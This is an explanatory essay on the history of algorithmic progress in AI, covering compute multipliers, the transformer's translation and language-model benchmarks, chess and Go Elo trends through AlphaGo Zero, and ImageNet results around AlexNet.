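In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described algorithmic progress as a stream of "compute multipliers", roughly compute-equivalent gains measured by cost. In a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he says that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and "every once in a while" very large ones of about 10. He guesses that the total is now about fourfold a year, but his wording leaves it unclear whether this includes better hardware.

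Progress slightly faster than fourfold a year could come from eight 1.2x improvements each year, or from one 10x improvement every 18 months with nothing in between. Amodei's description suggests a mixture of small and large improvements, but he gives no list of multipliers or dates that others could check.

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay that quotes Amodei, finds the total hard to believe. Fourfold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and even on a more cautious reading, he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes estimates a gain of about tenfold from core learning methods since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla. He attributes two- to threefold to mixture-of-experts networks, less than 1.5-fold to the smaller refinements in the MIT paper and about twofold to methods that the paper didn't test. He says he has no experience of training language models,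 and his original estimate was three- to fivefold, which he raised after readers objected.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buys more and drops to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is no more efficient than it was before the purchase. Counting both that improvement and the full growth in hardware would exaggerate progress. Readers offered a simpler explanation, that Amodei was describing the current rate and progress used to be slower. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up enough to matter.

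The disagreement affects how abrupt a large discovery would be. A new tenfold improvement would equal about 1.7 years of progress if the usual rate is fourfold a year, but nearly nine years if the rate is 30% a year, which is roughly Byrnes's estimate for core methods.

One commenter, who had an AI model write most of the comment, gave three pieces of evidence against an earlier version of Byrnes's essay. The first is that large training runs from 2019 to 2024 achieved between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, so better use of hardware contributed less than a twofold gain, whereas Byrnes had allowed for 20-fold. This lowers Byrnes's total, and he accepted that much efficiency work only offsets the difficulty of coordinating more chips.

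Second, the MIT ablations tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter listed 15 from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models and estimated that Muon alone gave about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that his team's paper covers methods only up to mid-2023 and that he considers several of the later ones important. Even minor innovations could matter in combination. Fifteen gains of 10% each would multiply to 4.2-fold, though the MIT ablations suggest that such gains overlap.

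The third piece of evidence is that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as the 2023 Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no obvious method in the Gopher paper to explain this and took it as a sign of large unlisted gains. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the difference could come from data. The comparison is also weak evidence of progress over time, because the older model was more efficient.

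Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models cheaply. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. According to Karpathy's figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests splitting this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data.

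Byrnes didn't test any of these numbers; he chose them as a plausible set that multiplies to 600. The experiment with 49 combinations, published seven months later, gives some support to his split between methods and data. It found a 3.7-fold gain from recipes and a 12.0-fold gain from data, where Byrnes had guessed 5 and 8. His figure for hardware may be too low, since Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of compute fell about 10-fold between 2019 and 2024. In that case, better methods, engineering and data together would explain a 60-fold drop in cost instead of a 100-fold one.

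## How the transformer performed when it appeared

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with LSTMs years after its invention, when researchers had learned how to train it well. Papers from the time show how much difference it made in 2017. Its inventors tested it mainly on machine translation, where research groups had reported scores on the same test sets since 2014. The usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one.

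### Attention before the transformer

The neural translators of 2014 were recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. An encoder network compressed the whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and a decoder network wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a separate list, h_j, for each source word j. Before the decoder writes output word i, it gives every source word a weight, α_ij, and works from the weighted sum:

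c_i = Σ_j α_ij · h_j

The weights for each output word add up to 1. This mechanism is called attention because the decoder can give more weight to the source words that matter for the next word of the translation.

Attention raised the English-French translation score from 17.8 to 26.8, and it helped most with long sentences. Longer training brought the score to 28.5, but Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3. Attention was a very large improvement over the previous neural method, but it did not set a record. Much of the remaining gap came from the network's small vocabulary, and the network scored slightly higher than Moses on sentences containing only words in that vocabulary.

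Two years later, a team at Google built a network without recurrence for a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström et al., 2016) describes the network, which matched words in the two sentences directly. The network equaled the best LSTM's accuracy of 86.3% with about a ninth as many parameters. Adding self-attention, which is attention between words in the same sentence, raised accuracy to 86.8%. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of the team, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in translation, which led to the transformer.

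### What changed in 2017

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them, but replaced recurrence with self-attention. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, for all words at once:

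Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of each key, and softmax produces the weights. The standard version makes eight such comparisons in parallel in each layer, a method called multi-head attention. The comparisons ignore word order, so the network also needs position encoding.

A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word of a sentence until it has processed the first 49. Graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, so this leaves much of their capacity unused. A transformer can process all 50 words together during training, although it still writes its translations one word at a time. Self-attention also needs fewer operations than recurrence when sentences are short. The number of operations grows as n²d for a self-attention layer and nd² for a recurrent one, where n is the number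 of words and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each word. With 50 words and the standard d of 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations, ignoring constant factors.

The ConvS2S system, introduced in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) a month before the transformer, could already be trained in parallel. It used convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbors, so information from distant words had to pass through several layers. The transformer's self-attention layers connect any two words directly. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to make long-range relationships easier to learn, but *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) tested that explanation and argued that other abilities could explain the transformer's strong results.

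### Scores and training costs

The strongest recurrent translator was GNMT, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The table gives Vaswani and colleagues' comparison. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, here eight.

| System | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | English-German training FLOP | English-French training FLOP |
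|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

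The transformer's result was more impressive for English-German translation than for English-French. On English-German, the base transformer beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with a seventh of the compute of a single GNMT network. On English-French, the big transformer scored 1.2 points more than the best earlier single network with about a fifth as much compute, but the base version did worse than all the others. The big transformer's English-French score is also uncertain, because the paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and 41.0 in its text. A score of 41.0 would put it behind both ensembles.

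### Less than a year ahead

English-German scores kept rising after 2017. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) set a record with a transformer trained in larger batches. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) beat that record with a network that replaced self-attention with a form of convolution. The early scores in the next table come from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015).

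| Date | System | English-German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | Phrase-based contest winner | 20.7 |
| August 2015 | Recurrent ensemble with attention | 23.0 |
| September 2016 | GNMT ensemble | 26.3 |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 |
| June 2018 | Transformer with larger batches | 29.3 |
| January 2019 | Dynamic convolutions | 29.7 |

From mid-2014 to May 2017, the best score rose by 5.7 points, or about 2 points a year. The transformer added 2 points within a month, so by AI Impacts' method it was about 0.9 years ahead of trend. Leaving out ensembles reduces this to about 0.7 years. For English-French, the transformer was about half a year ahead of earlier single networks. If ensembles are included, it was almost exactly on trend, because a ten-network ConvS2S ensemble had already reached 41.6 in May 2017.

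Progress didn't speed up afterwards either. English-German scores rose by only about 0.8 points a year between June 2017 and January 2019, less than half the earlier rate, though gains may get harder as scores rise.

Even these small leads are uncertain, because groups calculated BLEU differently. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that common methods of preparing the text before scoring could change the result for the same translations by up to 1.8 points. He couldn't determine which method Vaswani and colleagues had used. There are also two versions of the 2014 English-German test, one about 10% longer than the other. According to Ott and colleagues, the transformer's English-German training data came from the 2016 contest, whereas ConvS2S used the 2014 data. Another group's base transformer, trained on a single processor for *Accelerating Neural Transformer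 via an Average Attention Network* (2018), scored 26.4 instead of 27.3. An error of one point equals about half a year of progress on the English-German trend.

### Recurrent networks with the transformer's methods

Ten months later, a Google team that included two of the transformer's inventors published a fairer comparison, *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to know how much of the gain came from the new design and how much from the training techniques that arrived with it. They trained ConvS2S, the transformer and an improved recurrent network in the same software on the same data, but took GNMT's scores from the original paper.

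Chen and colleagues built the improved network, RNMT+, from GNMT. They added multi-head attention and layer normalization, and rearranged the encoder so that every layer processed the sentence in both directions. They trained the network with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and synchronous training, in which all processors finish a step before any of them starts the next.

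| System | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | Processor-hours, English-German | Processor-hours, English-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.7 | 39.0 | Not given | Not given |
| ConvS2S | 25.0 | 39.5 | 640 | 14,016 |
| Transformer, big | 27.9 | 40.7 | 768 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 28.5 | 41.0 | 1,280 | 3,840 |

The transformer had scored 3.3 points higher than GNMT on English-German translation quality, but RNMT+ scored 0.6 points higher than the transformer. RNMT+ still needed 1.7 to 2 times as many processor-hours to train. The two networks needed similar numbers of operations per sentence, so the transformer's saving in training time came mainly from making better use of parallel hardware.

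The 2017 paper did contribute to quality. It introduced multi-head attention, and removing this lowered the transformer's English-French score by 0.9 points and RNMT+'s by 0.6. Label smoothing, which the transformer's inventors had borrowed from image recognition, added 0.2 and 0.7 points respectively. But most of these improvements didn't depend on abandoning recurrence, and other researchers could have added several of them to recurrent networks earlier.

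The best designs were hybrids. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.1 on English-French translation, slightly higher than a purely transformer or purely recurrent model, while a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored only 39.9. So in 2018, translation results gave researchers little reason to think recurrence was obsolete.

### From translation to language models

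The transformer took longer to set records in language modeling. In July 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom reported that carefully tuned LSTMs outperformed several newer designs, though they didn't test the transformer. In August 2018, fourteen months after the transformer's debut, Al-Rfou and colleagues at Google used a 64-layer transformer to set two records for predicting text one character at a time.

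A month later, Baevski and Auli released *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*. Its final version reports a perplexity of 18.7 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous best was 29.2. The loss therefore fell by ln(29.2/18.7), or about 0.45. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress typically lowers loss by about 0.1 a year, so this drop equals more than four years of progress at that rate. It is the strongest evidence that the transformer caused a discontinuity.

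Only part of the gain came from using a large network. In 2019, Dai and colleagues' Transformer-XL, an extended transformer, reached a perplexity of 24.0 with 151 million parameters, compared with 33.0 for a recurrent network of the same size. However, the WikiText-103 record was already falling much faster than Ho and colleagues' average. It fell from 40.8 in December 2016 to 29.2 in March 2018, which is a fall in loss of about 0.26 a year. Baevski and Auli's result was only about 1.2 years ahead of that trend. This estimate is rough because the trend covers just fifteen months, but it is close to the one for English-German translation.

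OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, combined the transformer with pre-training, in which a network first learns to predict ordinary text and then trains briefly on a specific task. It raised the best score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 68.9 to 72.8. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI also tested versions of the model on a selection of tasks, where the full version averaged 74.7. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average by 5.6 points, to 69.1, and removing pre-training lowered it by 14.8 points, to 59.9. The 5.6 points may overstate the transformer's contribution, since the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve.

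Google's BERT reached 80.5 on GLUE in October 2018. Its smaller version had about as many parameters as GPT, so the effect of size can be measured separately. On an average that leaves out one of the tests, GPT scored 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. The smaller BERT's 4.5-point lead over GPT came mainly from different pre-training. BERT filled in missing words using the text on both sides, and it trained on about four times as much text. Tripling BERT's size added another 2.5 points. BERT and GPT were both transformers, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much better transformers were than recurrent networks.

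GLUE can't show how many years ahead either model was, because the benchmark had existed only since April 2018 and there was no earlier trend to compare the models with. Pre-training also had recent precursors, including ELMo, which used LSTMs.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed from their predecessors mostly in scale. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the first GPT, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, with only modest changes to the design. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much compute as the big transformer of 2017. The transformer's efficient use of parallel hardware made training at this scale more practical, and the MIT experiments suggest that its advantage over LSTMs grew with compute.

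This record fits the view that the idea was abrupt and its effects gradual better than the view that performance jumped in 2017. Even the idea was less abrupt than its reputation suggests, since attention dated from 2014, a network without recurrence from 2016, and ConvS2S already trained in parallel. A 2019 review, *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, calls attention the key innovation in neural translation and says that the transformer "slightly outperforms RNN models" while greatly reducing training time. The WikiText-103 result is a real objection to calling the effects gradual, but it came more than a year after the idea and fell far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

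## Playing-strength records in chess and Go

Machine translation had only a few years of comparable scores before the transformer, so the transformer's lead over the trend is hard to measure. Chess programs have a much longer record of Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. With a 200-point gap, the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, at any level of play.

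### Steady progress in chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and the ratings form a nearly straight line. They deviated most in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead of the trend. Grace calls this point "eye-catching" only because the rest of the series is so smooth.

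Part of the 2008 jump came from hardware. The association moved some programs to a faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. But two other rating lists also recorded large jumps without changing their hardware, so Rybka 3 was also an improvement.

A straight line in Elo can be read as slow progress or as exponential growth in quality. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) defends an earlier post that used chess to argue that exponentially better computers and algorithms can bring less than exponential gains in performance. Some readers had objected, favoring the second reading, and the formula given by srconstantin (2017) in *performance trends in ai* supports them, since every 400 points multiplies the ratio between two players' expected scores by ten. The choice doesn't affect the size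 of a discontinuity in years, because a line through the ratings is equivalent to an exponential through the ratios.

Other readers pointed out that the chess graph left out AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The strongest earlier programs used evaluation formulas that experts had refined by hand over several decades (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero played 100 games against one of these programs, Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Chess programs have gained very roughly 400 points a decade, so AlphaZero was at most two or three years ahead, and it ran on specialized chips that Stockfish couldn't use.

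In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions on ordinary processors. They reported a gain of around 100 points, again equal to two or three years of progress. These figures suggest that the jump Christiano had asked about in his debate with Yudkowsky was visible but modest. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up afterwards, because AI Impacts' series ends in 2018 and the top programs now draw most of their games against each other, which shrinks the differences between their ratings.

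### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go was much harder for programs than chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^124 in chess. Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but researchers doubted that any formula could score Go positions well enough, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

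Early Go programs that judged positions by random playouts reached only a weak amateur level. In 2006, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it plays a position out to the end of the game thousands of times and counts how often each side wins. It gives more of the later playouts to moves that have done well, so the search gradually concentrates on the best lines. Such programs reached a strong amateur level with help from patterns learned from expert games. Silver and colleagues describe tree search as the previous major breakthrough in computer Go.

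Progress then slowed. In 2012, the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap (four free moves at the start). A year later, Crazy Stone needed the same handicap to beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage's March 2016 analysis, also reports that the highest rank achieved by programs on KGS, an online Go server, rose more slowly.

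Neural networks brought new progress in Go. By about February 2015, according to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and a group at the University of Edinburgh had independently built networks that predict expert moves. These networks were weak players without search. The best previous result without search was an 11% win rate against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan amateur (higher dan numbers mean stronger players).

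Combining neural networks with search worked much better. Facebook's darkforest, built by one or two people, gained two to three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly played at around 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it now used neural networks. Brundage notes that DeepMind's published comparison left out these latest programs, which makes AlphaGo's lead look somewhat larger than it was.

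### What AlphaGo combined

AlphaGo also combined neural networks with tree search, but it used more kinds of network and far more resources. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from human games. This network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. The team then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, DeepMind used 30 million positions from self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

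During a game, the search concentrates on moves that the policy network favors. It scores each new position with

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast playout and λ is the weight on the playout.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's components separately. Without playouts (λ = 0), AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program. With the value network and playouts weighted equally (λ = 0.5), it won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one of them. A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points. After self-play training, the policy network won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi without using search.

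The gain therefore came from several parts that worked well together. The tree search method was nine years old, and the policy network was a type of network already successful in image recognition. The value network departed more from earlier work, which had tried to learn to evaluate Go positions using simple weighted sums of features.

### How much of the 2015 jump was hardware?

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) for the match. A version on a single machine, with 48 ordinary processors and eight GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

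The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. If p is the win rate, the difference in Elo is

D = 400 · log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

which gives about 210 points. More than 20 times as much hardware thus brought slightly less than one amateur dan, which Silver and colleagues equate with about 230 points. The distributed version's rating was 3,144, and a chart from DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900. Moving from a single machine to the cluster therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the total lead of 1,240 points.

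Brundage thinks this comparison still gives the method too much credit, because Crazy Stone used no GPUs. AlphaGo with one GPU was rated around 2,200. He describes this as only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, but its 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games. The one-GPU version also had only two seconds per move in that test, while programs in the main tournament had five.

The table converts these leads into years of progress, on the assumption that Go programs had been gaining one dan a year.

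| Version of AlphaGo | GPUs | Approximate lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 176 | 1,240 points | 5.4 |
| Single machine | 8 | 1,030 points | 4.5 |
| Single machine, one GPU | 1 | 300 points | 1.3 |

If the previous record was a year or two old, AlphaGo was three or four years ahead of trend with its full hardware and hardly ahead with one GPU. The one-GPU comparison is arguably too strict, though. Older programs had no neural networks to run on GPUs, so part of AlphaGo's advance was that it could use more hardware to play better.

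The assumed rate of progress matters even more. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of the time and predicted superhuman play in four years, so by that trend AlphaGo was about a year late. If the plateau is the relevant trend, AlphaGo could be more than ten years ahead, because its 1,240-point lead equals ten years of progress at about half a dan a year. AlphaGo may have returned computer Go to its earlier trend after the slow years.

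### What experts had expected

Silver and colleagues write that people had thought Go programs were at least a decade away from beating a professional. Coulom, one of the leading experts on the subject, had said so himself. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and others had been more optimistic. In early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, when superhuman Go would arrive, and Bowling said within five years. At a gathering of game-AI experts around that time, people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. So although AlphaGo won a decade earlier than some experts expected, it wasn't necessarily a decade ahead of the trend.

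Brundage argues that such forecasts should allow for effort and data as well as hardware. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, including strong Go players, and they had a large collection of human games. He concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams on small machines, but that it's unclear whether it departed from a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware. Nobody had calculated that adjusted trend, so his explanation is plausible but untested.

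He also points out that AlphaGo's level rose from amateur to professional through hardware alone. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, its first version might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. On that view, the size of the jump depended partly on when a rich company decided to work on Go.

### From Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo kept improving very quickly. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared four versions of it in their 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

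| Version | Known for | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games, October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Lee improved on its predecessor through changes in both method and hardware. DeepMind used larger networks, trained them for longer, trained the value network on better self-play games and switched to faster chips. Before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage had projected that extra hardware and thinking time alone might raise AlphaGo's rating to around 3,500, which he took to be roughly Lee's level.

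The next version, AlphaGo Master, gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee in ten months, or almost five dan. It used a twelfth as many TPUs, so playing hardware can't explain the gain. Silver and colleagues traced much of the difference to the network. Switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. They measured these improvements with AlphaGo Zero's search and training data, so the effects might have been smaller in AlphaGo Lee, but together they are large enough to account for the whole gain.

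AlphaGo Zero became the most famous version because it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. During training, the search uses the network to find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to imitate those moves and predict the winner, which makes the next round of search stronger. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won a match between them 100–0.

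AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points stronger than AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and training but had started from human games. This was the smallest rise in the table, even though learning without human data was a striking idea.

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly, but this took a great deal of computing power. In the first three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. With 150 moves per game, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about nine years. Playing took far less compute than before, but training still needed the resources of a company like Google.

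From Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Master, the best rating rose by about 2,960 points, or nearly 13 dan. At the trend rate of one dan a year, that rise would have taken nearly 13 years. AlphaGo Master appeared 15 months after the match with Fan Hui, so Go was more than 11 years ahead of trend. This exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only if AlphaGo's versions count as one event. The ratings may also exaggerate the rise, because they come from an internal tournament whose entrants were mostly versions of AlphaGo.

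### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He recalled Hanson doubting that architecture, an AI system's basic design, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialized components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than its predecessors. It also had a simpler design, and a single laboratory built it.

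Yudkowsky particularly emphasized how fast Go programs improved. In two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind was losing interest in the game. His own argument for abrupt progress had relied mainly on AI systems improving themselves, but Go programs had advanced this quickly without any such feedback. He said he wouldn't have predicted it and would have lost money betting against it.

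Hanson didn't dispute the speed, but replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow areas. For him, the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or methods for sorting lists. Architecture can matter a great deal for such a tool, but programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools. He thought that finding one more tool was little evidence of whether a few would ever be enough.

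A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing complicated, game-specific parts, so it was evidence that simple methods can replace complex ones. This is a fair point about Go, and the 600-point gain from an image-recognition design suggests that some architectural advances carry over between fields. But AlphaGo Master was nearly as strong and still used human games and handcrafted features, so discarding human knowledge explains little of the rise. Both men accepted that a better architecture can produce very fast gains in a narrow field.

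### Why Go was prone to jumps

Before AlphaGo, Go was the kind of neglected problem on which Christiano expects jumps. Teams were small and had modest computers, and researchers had only just begun applying image-recognition networks to the game, so DeepMind could introduce several improvements at once. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice games without waiting for outside data.

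AlphaZero played chess using much the same method that AlphaGo Zero used for Go. DeepMind's Go programs finished more than 3,000 points above the best earlier ones. In chess, where programmers had spent decades refining their evaluation formulas, AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points. Christiano's view predicts this difference, although chess programs may also have had less room to improve, and frequent draws hold down the measured lead.

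His view explains AlphaGo Master less well. By January 2017, Go was no longer a neglected problem, since DeepMind had been working on it for more than two years with a large team and plenty of hardware. DeepMind's program still improved by nearly five dan in ten months, and much of that gain apparently came from two changes to the network.

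## Results of the ImageNet and protein-structure contests

DeepMind rated AlphaGo in an internal tournament, and translation researchers calculated their own BLEU scores in slightly different ways. A public contest avoids both problems. The organizers give every entrant the same test, keep the answers hidden until the entries are in, and repeat the contest regularly. If many groups compete, the winning score is a good measure of what the field can do at the time. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 became famous by winning such contests.

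Contests are less good at showing how suddenly an advance arrived. They measure progress only once every year or two, so improvements that came month by month look like a single step. AlQuraishi (2018), a computational biologist who entered the protein-structure contest, adds in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that research groups in the field kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over.

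### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

In the ImageNet contest, programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. The table gives the winners' error rates when each program could make five guesses per image.

| Year | Winner | Error rate | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | – | – |
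| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

AlexNet's team also entered a version trained on extra images, and its error rate was 15.3%. The 15% in LeCun's account of the contest comes from this figure.

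AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of trend. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year. On a linear trend, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. The lead is four years if the trend is in the logarithm of the error rate, and six years if it is in the reciprocal.

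All three figures depend on a trend drawn through two points. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have been nearly nine years ahead if the 2011 winner had done one percentage point worse, and about two years ahead if it had done one point better. On the reciprocal scale, the same changes give a range from three years to almost twelve, a range that includes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

AlexNet's jump might look larger if the data went back before 2010. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* describes accuracy in object detection, a related task, as flat for years before it began to rise in 2012 or 2013. If image classification was equally stagnant before 2010, the improvement from 2010 to 2011 was unusually fast, and AlexNet was further ahead of the long-run trend than AI Impacts calculated.

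### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that detects the same small visual patterns anywhere in an image. By 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had trained deep convolutional networks on graphics processors and won contests for recognizing handwritten Chinese characters and traffic signs. On the traffic signs, their error rate of 0.54% was less than half the human average of 1.16%. The task was much narrower than ImageNet, with only 43 kinds of sign, but the same basic approach was already beating its rivals a year before AlexNet.

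Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton applied the approach to a much larger dataset. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games. It used a simple activation function that sped up training. The team also enlarged the dataset with altered copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

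Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and that averaging five networks lowered it to 16.4%. Using a narrower network that fitted on one processor raised the error rate by 1.2 points, as did leaving out a form of normalization. Each of these choices explains only a small part of the 9.4-point improvement over the 2011 winner. Most of the gain probably came from using a large, deep convolutional network at all, which these tests didn't vary.

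Cireşan's successes came in other contests, so they don't appear in the ImageNet record, which makes the underlying advance look more abrupt than it was.

### A faster trend after 2012

AlexNet's improvement was the largest in percentage points but only the third largest as a share of the previous winner's error rate, behind GoogLeNet's and ResNet's. Between 2012 and 2017, the winning error rate fell by an average of 33% a year, close to AlexNet's 36% and far above the 9% fall the year before AlexNet. In relative terms, 2012 was mainly the start of a faster trend.

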